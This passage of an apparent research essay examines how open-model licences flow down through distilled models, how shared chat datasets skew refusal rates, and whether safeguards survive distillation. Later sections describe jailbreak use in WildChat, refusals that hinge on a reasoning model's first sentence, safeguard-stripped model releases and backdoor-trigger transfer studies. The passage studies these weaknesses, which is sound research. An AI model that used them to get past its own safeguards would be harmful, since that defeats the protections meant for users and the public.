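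If that argument fails, the software company must put the same restrictions in its contract with a letting agency that buys the phone model, and the agency must do the same if it passes the model on. The terms set no limit on the number of generations. They also provide that anyone who uses a derivative agrees to them, which would give Google a direct contract with the agency. A court would still ask whether the agency had fair notice, which it would have only if each earlier seller had passed on the paperwork.

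The chain of contracts ends much sooner if the start-up publishes its 50,000 summaries instead of selling the student. Outputs are not derivatives, so the start-up can post them without attaching any terms. A stranger could then download the summaries and train a model on them without using Gemma or seeing its terms. That model may fit Google's definition of a derivative, but Google would have no contract with the person who made it.

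The RAIL licences for BLOOM and Stable Diffusion work in much the same way. Meta's naming requirement is narrower and seems to stop after one generation. It applies to people who use Llama or its outputs, and a developer that trains on the answers of a derived model named "Llama Xxxx" has not used either one.

### What *Jacobsen v. Katzer* made possible

Programmers had a similar problem long before language models. Someone who gives software away cannot easily prove that a breach of the licence cost them money, so a contract claim is worth little. Open-source licences therefore rely on copyright. Copying a protected program requires permission, which the licence gives on certain conditions. Someone who copies the program and breaks a condition infringes the copyright. If the licence states the same rule only as a promise, someone who breaks it still has permission to copy, and the owner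 can sue only for breach of contract.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* established that an open-source licence could make its permission to copy conditional. Robert Jacobsen managed a group of volunteers who wrote software for controlling model trains and released it free under the Artistic License. Matthew Katzer's company, which sold competing software, copied some of the group's files but left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the required description of its changes. A trial judge thought this was at most a breach of contract and refused to order Katzer to stop.

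In August 2008 the Federal Circuit, an appeals court, disagreed. The licence permitted copying "provided that" the user followed the attribution rules, and under California contract law those words normally create a condition. The court also rejected the idea that people who give their work away have nothing to lose, since free distribution can build a reputation and attract other programmers who improve the work. Katzer later agreed to pay Jacobsen $100,000 in a settlement.

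Google seems to have drafted the Gemma terms with the distinction between conditions and promises in mind. A developer may distribute Gemma and its derivatives "if you meet all of the following conditions", and the list that follows includes the flow-down duties. The use restrictions are in a separate section that begins "You must not", which reads more like a promise. Google could argue that they are conditions too, because another clause permits use "only in accordance with" the terms. Meta's Llama 3.1 clause, under which a developer "shall" include "Llama" in the model's name, is harder to read as a condition.

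Drafting alone may not be enough, however. Blizzard's terms forbade players of the online game World of Warcraft from using a program to play for them while they were away. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that players who did so had broken a contract but had not infringed copyright, because a condition has to concern something that copyright lets the owner control, such as copying or distribution. Google's terms send disputes to courts in Santa Clara County, California, where federal judges must follow the Ninth Circuit. A rule about passing on notices with each copy might pass the Ninth Circuit's test, but a rule against using Gemma for fraud would have more difficulty, as Blizzard's rule against automated play did.

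### When there is no copyright to withdraw

The volunteers in Jacobsen owned the copyright in the files they had written. Model weights may have no copyright, because an automated process computes them, and a model's outputs mostly have none. Where there is no copyright, a developer doesn't need the licence's permission to use the material, so breaking a licence condition doesn't infringe copyright.

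Even if courts decided that copyright protects weights, the start-up in the example would infringe only if it broke a licence condition and kept copying Gemma itself. The student model's weights are new, so the software company that buys it needs no copyright permission from Google. Google can define "Model Derivative" broadly in a contract, but that does not extend its copyright.

Without copyright, Google has a contract claim against the start-up and perhaps against each later company that agreed to the restrictions. If Google ends the agreement because of a breach, the start-up must delete Gemma and every derivative it holds, including the student. In this respect Google's claim is stronger than those of commercial assistant providers, because the standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI contain no express promise to delete a distilled model. Google's deletion clause covers only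 copies in the start-up's possession or control, so a buyer that already has the student could keep it.

Google would also have to prove that the start-up accepted the terms. Meta makes acceptance easier to prove by asking people for contact details before they download Llama 2 from its official page, but anyone can get an open-weight model from somebody else's copy. Damages would be small because the model was free. The start-up could also argue that federal copyright law preempts the contract.

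No court appears to have decided whether such a clause can bind the developer of a student model. Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that model creators had suspended some accounts for breaches of their terms but had never sought damages or a court order. Suspension doesn't work against people who download a model's weights, because they can use the model without an account.

### How often people comply

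In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to licence terms as datasets are used to train models and models are built into applications. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from the hosting site Hugging Face up to April 2025, then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for applications that used any of 9,112 popular models. To exclude projects that only mentioned a model in a comment, they analysed the structure of the code and looked for commands that load or run one. This left 136,375 repositories using 6,999 models.

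The researchers grouped the licences into categories and made a table of which ones could be combined. One category was machine-learning licences, which often limit use and impose duties that pass to later users. Two licences conflicted if one required something the other prohibited, or if the application dropped terms it had to carry forward.

By this test, licences conflicted in 17.5% of links from a dataset to a model and 35.5% of links from a model to an application. Only 0.4% of the links from models under machine-learning licences led to an application that also had a machine-learning licence. Most of the linked applications used a permissive licence such as MIT instead.

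The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how the researchers treated machine-learning licences. When they applied a European Union compatibility table to the same links, the rate was 3.2%, and a table from an earlier academic study gave 1.1%. Neither table accounts for use restrictions in the way theirs does. In 85% of the conflicts they found, a permissive licence had replaced a machine-learning one. Without those cases, their rate would have been about 5%.

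Some of those cases are probably not breaches. If an application published under MIT downloads Llama from Meta's page when somebody runs it, the MIT licence covers the programmer's code, and the programmer has arguably not distributed Llama. The researchers also looked for terms in licence and notice files, so they would miss restrictions in a company's customer contracts. The 0.4% figure is good evidence that use restrictions rarely appear in the files that accompany an application, but weaker evidence that developers broke the law.

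In a 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues, the same research group, checked compliance with the easier duties of permissive licences. They scanned 28,724 chains in which the dataset, the model and the application all had such licences, looking for the licence text and a copyright notice. Only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models had both, compared with 74.2% of the applications. Even when a model had both, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept its notice. The researchers warn that people who rely on a licence label alone may be using a work outside the terms of its licence.

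These results suggest that flow-down clauses will work poorly. If most people who upload a model under the MIT licence don't attach its one-page text, they are unlikely to draft enforceable use restrictions for their customers. Neither audit traced models trained on another model's outputs. Compliance is probably worse for those models, because developers who fine-tune a model often name it on the new model's page, while a distiller can leave the teacher out.

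### Whether the clauses are worth having

People sometimes follow these licences without a lawsuit. In *please add LLama3 prefix to the model name* on Hugging Face, a user called vasilee asked a developer to comply with Meta's naming rule. The developer added "Llama 3" to the end of the name, was told that it belonged at the beginning, and moved it. A naming rule suits this kind of pressure because anyone who knows which model produced the training data can check compliance by reading the new model's name.

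Large companies have more reason to comply with a licence than hobbyists, because they have lawyers, money to lose and customers who ask where their software came from. Meta's FAQ covers in detail whether a company outside the EU may let its European staff work with Llama models that the licence withholds from European companies. Those questions probably came from corporate lawyers, since hobbyists seldom worry about such things. A clear licence can also settle arguments inside a company. An engineer who objects to using Gemma for some purpose can point to Google's list of prohibited uses, even if Google would never find out about it.

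Policymakers have also relied on these terms. In 2024 Meta cited its Llama 2 use policy when a US government agency asked about the risks of open models. The agency considered having officials review licences before companies release weights. California's AI Transparency Act requires models to come with certain terms. Henderson and Lemley object that governments should not depend on terms that no court has tested.

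The terms can also be hard to apply. If a developer uses Gemma 3 to write 2% of its training data, perhaps only to improve the new model's grammar, it is unclear whether the developer has transferred patterns of Gemma's output so that the new model "performs similarly". The BLOOM licence forbids using the model or its derivatives to disparage others, which could cover a harsh restaurant review. A company with cautious lawyers might avoid both models while a careless competitor uses them and faces no consequences.

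Each additional teacher model can add licence terms that a developer must follow. A developer that trains on answers from both Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 must begin the model's name with "Llama" and pass on Google's restrictions, although neither company's licence mentions the other's. NVIDIA's page for one model refers users to NVIDIA's trial terms and open model licence, Apache 2.0, the Gemma terms and the Gemma prohibited use policy. A developer who wants to comply has to read all five and decide which parts apply.

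Providers have few ways to catch people who break their licences. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) calls the tools for tracking compliance with licences "severely lacking" and suggests better systems for reporting violations publicly. It also warns that developers may respond by deliberately making their models worse at certain tasks. Google's terms reserve the right to restrict misuse remotely, but Google cannot switch off a model on a computer it has no connection to. By 2 December, the day after Amazon released Ergo, people had posted versions with the safeguards removed, in breach of the licence.

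When open models have caused serious harm, public authorities have been able to use laws that do not depend on a licence. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that made fake nude images of real people, alleging that they had used modified versions of open-source image generators. The lawsuit relied on California's unfair competition law, which applied to the operators whether or not they had accepted a model's terms.

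## What users choose to share, and how it skews training data

A provider's terms rarely bind a developer who downloads chats that other people posted, but the developer gets only the conversations those people thought worth posting. These may be quite unlike the assistant's ordinary conversations, and may contain far fewer or far more refusals.

### ShareGPT, Vicuna and Bard

After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, people at first shared their conversations mostly as screenshots. On 5 December, the developer Steven Tey announced ShareGPT, a browser extension that Tey and Dom Eccleston had built to turn a conversation into a web page with its own link. People used it more than 4,500 times within days, according to *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links*. Tey invited them to share their "wildest" conversations, and the extension's Chrome Web Store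 listing, *ShareGPT*, uses the same word.

The Vicuna Team (2023), a group of students and advisers from Berkeley, Stanford and other universities, collected about 70,000 of these conversations. The team removed some, split long ones and trained Meta's LLaMA model to reproduce ChatGPT's side of each exchange. Training the 13-billion-parameter version took a day and cost about $300. The team got ChatGPT's answers for free, whereas Stanford researchers had spent about $500 on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model to train the earlier Alpaca model. When GPT-4 graded Vicuna and ChatGPT on 80 questions, Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's, though the team called the evaluation "non-scientific".

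In March 2023, The Information reported that the AI researcher Jacob Devlin had resigned from Google after warning its chief executive about Bard, Google's rival to ChatGPT. Devlin went to work for OpenAI. According to Thurrott's summary of the report, he had said that Bard's team "appeared to be relying on information from ShareGPT". Some Google employees thought this would break OpenAI's terms. One source said that Google had since stopped using ChatGPT data.

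Google denied the allegation, as TechRadar's *Google denies that Bard AI copied ChatGPT’s homework* reported. A spokesman told The Verge that "Bard is not trained on any data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT". When The Verge asked whether Google had ever used such data, he only referred to that statement, according to BGR. The denial is in the present tense, so it does not contradict the source who said Google had stopped using the data. But the allegation came from unnamed sources and a researcher who had joined a competitor, and it remains unproven.

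People who handled ShareGPT's conversations disagreed about what rules applied to the data. An anonymous 4chan user allegedly scraped a large number of conversations before ShareGPT closed its API. A copy on Hugging Face, *ShareGPT90K*, is labeled CC0, meaning the owner gives up all rights. The uploader reasoned that nobody owns a model's output, and that OpenAI's terms don't apply to people who use the dataset without using OpenAI's service. This overlooks the questions, which people wrote and may own, and the uploader had no power to give up their rights. The Vicuna Team was more cautious, keeping its copy private and making its public demonstration subject to OpenAI's terms and ShareGPT's privacy practices.

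### From a chat to a training example

A conversation passes through several stages of selection before a student model trains on it, beginning with who uses the assistant. ShareGPT's contributors had started using ChatGPT within months of its release and had installed a tool to publish their chats. About 92% of their turns (a question and its answer) were in English.

Users then choose what to post. Someone who gets a spreadsheet formula corrected has little reason to publish the exchange. *sharetrawl*, a collection of shared chats updated weekly, warns that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous".

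A collector also has to find the chat. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive for share-page addresses, which favours links that people posted publicly over links they sent to one friend. Conversations can also drop out later. Yan and colleagues reported 142,808 conversations, but the language-filtered release that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) used in August 2026 held 129,584.

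Curators then delete material they don't want. The Vicuna Team filtered out some inappropriate and low-quality chats, which probably removed refusals too, since refusals tend to follow inappropriate requests. Other curators deleted refusals deliberately, which removed examples of the provider's policy being applied. *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum* (2023) found refusals by searching for phrases such as "As an AI", and *GEITje 7B Ultra* (2024) found them by searching for apologies.

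Users' choices about what to share could change how often refusals appear in published conversations, even if the assistant's behavior stays the same. In an example with invented numbers, people hold 100,000 conversations with an assistant, and 5,000 contain a refusal. If people share 0.2% of the conversations with refusals and 1% of the rest, they publish 10 with a refusal and 950 without, so about 1% of the shared conversations contain a refusal. If they instead share 5% of the conversations with refusals, as curiosities, and still share 1% of the rest, they publish 250 with a refusal, and the proportion rises to about 21%.

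In general, if r is the proportion of all conversations that contain a refusal and r′ is the proportion of shared ones, then

r′ / (1 − r′) = r / (1 − r) × (sharing rate of refused chats / sharing rate of other chats)

The skew depends only on the ratio of the two sharing rates, so if people share more of everything, the dataset grows but stays equally skewed. Later stages multiply the odds in the same way. If a curator deletes nine in ten of the 250 refused chats and keeps everything else, 25 of the remaining 975 chats are refusals, or 2.6%. A developer who sees only that final percentage cannot tell whether people seldom posted refusals or posted many that a curator removed.

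The invented 5% is not far from real refusal rates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives rates of 2.3% to 4.3% for three open-weight models on 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a large collection of ChatGPT conversations. The public version of WildChat leaves out toxic prompts, so the models would probably have refused more often on the full set. The two sharing rates are much harder to estimate, and without them nobody can say whether refusals are rarer or more common in shared conversations than in all conversations.

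Indirect evidence points in both directions. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied what users do after a refusal. The study relies on the fact that a model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer a nearly identical one later. For about half of the models that Kireyev could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, and users who stop there have less to share.

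Kireyev found that users of one model, Koala-13B, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue a chat after a refusal. Only about 3 points of this remained after he adjusted for what they had asked, because people who made such requests tended to leave early anyway. The unadjusted figures are more relevant to a dataset, because refused chats were shorter whatever the reason, and a short chat supplies fewer answers to train on. Even if 21% of shared conversations contained a refusal, a much smaller proportion of the answers might be refusals.

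Other users keep trying after a refusal. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Someone who eventually gets round a refusal may well want to share the chat to show others how, and that chat would contain both the refusal and the answer the provider had tried to prevent. People also post refusals that strike them as odd, which is how Grok's refusal in OpenAI's name became public.

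### Sharing afterwards, or chatting on the record

Researchers have also gathered conversations by offering free access to models. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected chats from two websites where anyone could use OpenAI's models without an account after agreeing that the researchers could record and publish the chats. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) collected conversations from a free site that offered 25 models and let visitors compare two side by side. Visitors consented by accepting the site's terms.

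ShareGPT and ShareChat contain conversations that people had and then decided to publish. ShareChat covers five platforms (ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude) from April 2023 to October 2025. The table describes WildChat as its makers did in 2024. The toxicity figures come from OpenAI's moderation tool.

| Collection | Conversations | Turns per conversation | Tokens per answer | English | Toxic user turns |
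|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 94,145 | 3.51 | 348 | 92% of turns | 0.16% |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | 4.62 | 1,115 | 62% of conversations | 2.9% |
| WildChat | 1,039,785 | 2.54 | 441 | 53% of turns | 6.05% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 2.02 | 216 | 78% of turns | 3.08% |

Shared conversations are longer on average, perhaps because people publish a chat once it has produced something worth sharing. But a few very long chats raise ShareChat's average. Its median is two turns overall and one for Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. ShareChat's long answers may also have little to do with sharing, since it includes models from 2025 and the other three collections end by May 2024.

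The mix of languages in each dataset depends on who had access. WildChat has far more Chinese and Russian than the others, at 13% and 12% of turns, and about a quarter of its conversations came from IP addresses in Russia and China. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in either country, so WildChat's free site, which required no account, was probably more attractive there. Japanese is the second most common language in ShareChat, at 18%.

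Topics are harder to compare because each team sorted them differently. In a sample of WildChat's English conversations, 62% were requests for creative writing or help with writing, and 7% were about coding. Coding and software were the largest subject in LMSYS-Chat-1M. In ShareChat, 40% of requests were for information and 12% were for technical help. Zhao and colleagues mapped 10,000 opening questions from each of several datasets by similarity in meaning. WildChat's questions spanned nearly the full range of ShareGPT's and extended beyond it.

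Political conversation allows a better comparison because Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, applied the same classifier to three of the collections. Zu found political content in 3.3% of WildChat's conversations, 3.9% of LMSYS-Chat-1M's and 18.7% of ShareChat's. People who shared their chats also expressed opinions or made arguments more often, doing so in a quarter of ShareChat's political messages, compared with 9.4% across all three collections. Part of this difference remained after Zu adjusted for model, language, length and topic.

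Zu's classifier agreed with human coders on 85% of a test set and tended to overcount political content. Such errors could inflate all three figures but are unlikely to create a fivefold gap between them. Sharing may not have caused the whole gap, because ShareChat also covers different platforms and a longer period.

Yan and colleagues attribute ShareChat's lower toxicity to people's choice of what to share. The comparison with WildChat supports this explanation, but the one with LMSYS-Chat-1M doesn't, because the LMSYS figure of 3.08% comes from a sample of only 1,000 conversations, too few to distinguish it from ShareChat's 2.9%. The toxicity rates of the two shared collections, ShareChat and ShareGPT, also differ by a factor of 18. Grok's looser style doesn't explain this gap, since the rate for ChatGPT users within ShareChat is 2.8%. Someone may have filtered the surviving copies of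 ShareGPT, or OpenAI's moderation tool may have become stricter between the two studies.

Yan and colleagues also argue that people tend to behave more acceptably when they know they are being recorded. WildChat is nevertheless the most toxic of the four, which suggests that this was not the main influence on its content. Its users were anonymous and had no account to lose, which may have attracted people who wanted what OpenAI forbids. Nearly nine in ten of its toxic user turns were sexual. A small number of persistent users contributed heavily. For example, 211 people submitted one well-known jailbreak (a prompt meant to get round a model's safeguards) 3,903 times. Recording may also have kept out people with confidential work or private troubles, and their absence would be much harder to detect than toxic messages.

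The chats in LMSYS-Chat-1M reflect the purpose of the site they came from. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes them as evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models, often starting with hostile or explicit prompts. Zheng and colleagues suspected that scripts had submitted some batches of near-identical questions. Their site offered Vicuna by default, so 490,712 of the conversations, almost half, are with Vicuna-13B, and only 7,304 are with GPT-4. Because Vicuna learned ChatGPT's style from ShareGPT, a developer who trains on the whole collection indirectly gets a great deal of that style.

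### Newer collections and their licences

The sharetrawl collection extends ShareChat. By 9 September 2026 it held 244,484 conversations from nine platforms, including the Chinese assistants Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. About 31% of the links came from ShareChat's list. The maintainers found the rest in web archives, public code, security scans, social networks and Chinese WeChat articles. They exclude child-abuse material before each release.

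The mix of assistants depends heavily on where collectors look. Grok accounts for about 10% of ShareChat's conversations but 33% of sharetrawl's, while ChatGPT's share falls from 72% to 47%. For sharetrawl, the maintainers used one model to screen the chats for harm and Claude Opus 4.8 to grade those that might be harmful. They flagged 10.4% of Grok's conversations, 4.1% of ChatGPT's, 2.3% of Perplexity's and 6.15% of all conversations. Adding more Grok chats would raise the overall rate even if each assistant's rate stayed the same. The overall rate also isn't comparable with the figures in the table, because its largest category is misinformation, which OpenAI's moderation tool doesn't look for.

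These collections have stricter licences than the CC0 copy of ShareGPT. LMSYS-Chat-1M's licence forbids redistribution. ShareChat and sharetrawl allow only non-commercial use, so a company that trained a paid assistant on either would break the licence. Both also require anyone who uses the data to follow the terms of the platforms that produced it. A developer who downloads ShareChat may therefore have promised Yan and colleagues, though not OpenAI, to follow OpenAI's terms.

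Sharetrawl also asks developers to filter the data before training on it and to delete any conversation that its maintainers later withdraw. Anyone who appears in a chat or holds rights in it can request its removal. These conditions apply to copies of the conversations. They don't require developers to retrain a model already trained on a withdrawn chat, or require the model to follow any provider's usage policy.

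### What a different set of chats does to a student

Two experiments compared student models trained on different conversations. In one, Zhao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on WildChat, using the Vicuna Team's code and settings. The resulting model, WildLlama, scored 6.35 on MT-bench, a set of two-part questions that GPT-4 grades out of ten. The Vicuna model of the same size scored 6.13.

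WildLlama did particularly well at role-play and coding. The role-play result fits WildChat's large amount of creative writing, but coding was a small part of the sample that Zhao and colleagues sorted by topic. The topics people chose therefore explain only part of the result, and a second training run might change a difference as small as 0.22.

Zheng and colleagues separated the questions from the answers a little better. They trained Llama 2 separately on two selections from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The first contained chats with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the second contained chats with open models that users had voted for. They compared the resulting models with Vicuna, again using MT-bench, and also using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

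| Student | Conversations | Training tokens | MMLU (%) | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before this training | None | None | 42.4 | 3.95 |
| Vicuna-7B | ShareGPT | 370 million | 49.8 | 6.17 |
| HighQuality-7B | 45,000 with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | 33 million | 47.7 | 6.03 |
| Upvote-7B | 39,000 with open models | 19 million | 45.0 | 5.86 |

HighQuality-7B came close to Vicuna with less than a tenth of the training text, so Zheng and colleagues concluded that their visitors' questions were about as useful as ShareGPT's. They described Upvote-7B's results as markedly lower and attributed this to the weaker answers of open models. But Upvote-7B scored 0.17 below HighQuality-7B on MT-bench, hardly more than the 0.14 by which HighQuality-7B trailed Vicuna. Upvote-7B was also trained on much less text. The researchers also warn that their visitors may have typed in some of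 the test questions.

In both experiments, how people came to publish their chats made little difference to the students' general ability. This is good news for a developer who wants a capable student cheaply, but the benchmarks, MMLU and MT-bench, barely measure safeguards. They test whether a model can answer, and contain few if any requests that an assistant should refuse. A student trained on data with 1% refusals could get the same scores as one trained on data with 21%.

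Zheng and colleagues also tested safeguards by sending 50 jailbreak prompts to several models and counting how often OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the answers. Although Vicuna-13B was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, the tool flagged 66% of its answers, compared with 34% each for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT.

ShareGPT's contents may be part of the reason. At a rate of 0.16%, its roughly 330,000 turns would include only about 530 toxic requests, so a model trained on them would have had few examples of how ChatGPT handled such requests. But OpenAI also gave its models safety training that the Vicuna Team did not repeat, and the test cannot separate the two explanations. An experiment could separate them by training the same model on the same chats several times, changing only the number of refusals.

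### Shared chats and the provider's assistant

A collection of shared chats also records how an assistant behaved when people used it. In WildChat's conversations from April and May 2023, OpenAI's models produced toxic turns at a higher rate than their users did. The models' rate dropped sharply after June, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's June 27 update. The Vicuna Team had gathered its conversations by the end of March, so the update had no effect on the answers in its copy or on a model already trained on them.

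In OpenAI's own study of ChatGPT, which Zu cites for comparison, practical guidance, information and writing made up more than three-quarters of conversations. Only 11% of messages expressed something rather than asking a question or requesting work. Someone who judged ChatGPT's users by ShareChat would think them much more political and argumentative than they probably are.

The same caution applies to anyone who counts refusals in shared chats to find out how strictly a provider enforces its usage policy. A low count could mean that the assistant refuses too little, that people don't post its refusals or that a curator removed them. OpenAI could settle much of this for ChatGPT by comparing refusal rates in shared and unshared chats for the same model in the same month, because it now hosts the shared chats and also has records of the unshared ones. Outside researchers can count refusals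 only in the chats that people made public.

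## Which of a provider's rules survive in a model trained on its outputs

Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum both expect models distilled without permission to lack their teacher's safeguards. Anthropic warns that dangerous capabilities could spread "with many protections stripped out entirely". Sokhansanj considers this unsettled and suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) study whether distillation transfers safeguards or removes them. Several research groups have run relevant experiments, although most used open-weight models as teachers, not Claude or ChatGPT.

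A student model never had its teacher's safeguards, so it is slightly misleading to say they were "stripped out". The student starts with whatever safeguards its own earlier training gave it. After distillation, it may refuse less often than its teacher but more often than it did before. Measuring the effect of distillation requires testing the student before and after, but many published tests compare it with a different model instead.

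### How a student learns to refuse, or stops refusing

A student model learns refusals from its training data the same way it learns anything else in that data. If the data include a few thousand requests for malware or forged documents, each followed by a refusal, the student will probably refuse similar requests that were not in the data.

A developer who asks the teacher only for code rarely gets a refusal, so the answers reflect almost none of the teacher's limits on weapons or fraud. The student's response to a request for a nerve agent recipe therefore depends on its base model and any safety training the developer added. A base model trained only to continue text has little tendency to refuse.

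A model that has already had safety training starts with more protection, but distillation can weaken that protection. If every training example answers the question, training makes the model more likely to answer questions in general, which can include harmful ones. By 2023, researchers had found that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless examples could have this effect. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports the same for distillation. Student models from several families became better at ordinary tasks but also complied with more harmful requests. The prompt template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message begins and ends, made the damage worse. These experiments used general instructions, so they don't show whether training on code or mathematics, which distillers mostly want, would have the same effect.

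### ChatGPT's manner without its knowledge

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early study of chatbots trained on another model's outputs, found that they picked up some of that model's restraint. The researchers collected ChatGPT's answers from public sources, most of them without querying OpenAI's service. They used about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. They trained GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data.

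The students, LLaMA models trained on ChatGPT's outputs, mainly acquired its style. Before training, LLaMA produced a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. Afterwards it did so in 81%, nearly as often as a second answer from ChatGPT did (83%). Crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model wrote them, and rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score fell from 20 to 15 after training, while ChatGPT scored 31. Another copy, trained on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers resembling the test, reached 27.

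Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's outputs learned its refusals much as they learned its style. They tested the models on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to lead models into offensive text. The more imitation data a model was trained on, the less toxic its output became, because it learned to abstain in much the way ChatGPT did. They concluded that a developer with a strong base model could use imitation to avoid paying people to write safety examples.

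This is evidence against the Forum's view, at least for students trained on a broad mixture of chats. But the base models had received no safety training, so almost any collection of polite conversations might have made them less toxic. Declining to finish an offensive sentence is also easier than resisting someone determined to get a harmful answer. A student can evidently copy ChatGPT's response to crude provocation and still be much more vulnerable to jailbreaks. On jailbreak prompts, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged Vicuna's answers about twice as often as those of ChatGPT's own models.

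The study's finding about style has held up better than its pessimistic conclusion about capability. Developers have since distilled long worked solutions instead of casual chats, and DeepSeek's small student models improved greatly at mathematics after training on R1's solutions. This change also matters for safeguards, because worked solutions may contain even fewer refusals than chats.

### What DeepSeek's students refuse

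DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's outputs. DeepSeek owned R1, but distillation works the same way with or without the owner's permission. Because anyone can download these models, researchers have tested them more thoroughly than any other distilled ones.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues at the telecoms company China Unicom compared the six students with the chat versions of Qwen and Llama in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). The benchmark was in Chinese and covered discrimination, commercial violations and other risks. They then gave the students further safety training on about 50,000 examples and tested them again.

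| Average of six models | Refused risky questions | Gave responsible replies | Gave harmful replies | Identified risky content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat versions of Qwen and Llama | 60.65% | 55.58% | 5.58% | 76.17% |
| R1's students | 59.36% | 50.65% | 3.13% | 74.00% |
| R1's students after safety training | 66.92% | 65.88% | 1.55% | 83.12% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that distillation had damaged the models' safety. Their figures support this for discrimination, where every student model refused less often than its paired chat version. Overall, though, the refusal rate fell by just over one point, and harmful replies fell by almost half.

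The comparison also has a flaw that matters more than the size of the differences. Most of the students were not trained from the chat versions they are compared with. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) explains that DeepSeek made the students examined in the paper by fine-tuning base models, with no reinforcement learning. Alibaba and Meta had made their chat versions separately from the same base models. DeepSeek's list of starting points shows that five of the six students were made from base models.

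The sixth, the 70-billion-parameter Llama student, did start from Meta's chat version, so its results can be compared before and after distillation. It refused 52.48% of risky questions before and 55.08% after. Its harmful replies fell from 6.91% to 3.46%, but its accuracy at identifying risky content in multiple-choice questions also fell, from 87.43% to 82.58%. Its refusals seem to have survived distillation, though one model is limited evidence.

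In the other five pairs, the students had never received Alibaba's or Meta's safety training, yet they refused 60.2% of risky questions on average, compared with 62.3% for the siblings that had. They must have learned to refuse from the R1 data or from their base models' original training text. Testing the plain base models would have shown which, but Zhang and colleagues did not include them. R1 itself refused about 68%, judging from the averages they report with and without it, so its students were only somewhat more permissive.

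Some of that caution reflects Chinese content rules, since the benchmark includes questions on topics such as inciting separatism. R1 was also a weak teacher by other measures. Zhang and colleagues cite a test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania in which R1 complied with all 50 harmful prompts, a weakness that a student would have inherited if it copied R1 faithfully.

Other tests of distilled reasoning models give mixed results because "safety" covers several behaviours, so whether a provider's safeguards seem to have survived depends on which rule is tested. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared such models with ordinary chat models. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced toxic text 20.28% of the time, compared with 17.72% for the chat models. They also agreed with stereotypes about twice as often (10.50% against 4.91%). But they leaked private information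 less often in one attack designed to extract it (49.70% of cases against 96.53%).

The refusals that do survive may also be shallow. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined where in its written reasoning a model decides to refuse. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1, whether it refused depended heavily on the opening sentence of that reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the decision developed more gradually. The study suggests that a student trained to imitate written reasoning may learn to write out deliberation without fully using it to decide. If so, a user who can influence the first sentence may be able to get around the refusal. But the two models differ in many other ways, so distillation is only one possible cause of the difference.

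### Refusals that developers try to pass on

Even when a developer deliberately includes refusals in the training data, the student may not learn them properly. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make three small models safer by training them on a teacher's safe answers. Jailbreaks became more successful against all three. When the researchers used only simple refusals instead, the success rate fell by 6.67% for a Llama model and 1.71% for a Qwen model, but still rose by 6.98% for a Gemma model. All three also became worse at arithmetic word problems. The researchers see the loss of safety as a data selection problem, which seems fair given how much the results changed with the selection.

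*SafeSteer* (2026) got better results with a more targeted method. It made a teacher model so prone to refusing that the teacher turned down nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the student became safer without learning to refuse harmless requests. A developer who controls the training can evidently keep the useful part of a teacher's caution and leave out the rest, even if the provider wants its rules copied exactly.

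Narrow rules seem particularly likely to get lost. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) studied teacher models with a "backdoor" that made them refuse almost every time a prompt contained a hidden trigger. Students trained on the teachers' written answers inherited little of this behavior. Students trained on the teachers' full probabilities for each token inherited considerably more, but customers of a commercial assistant usually see only the text.

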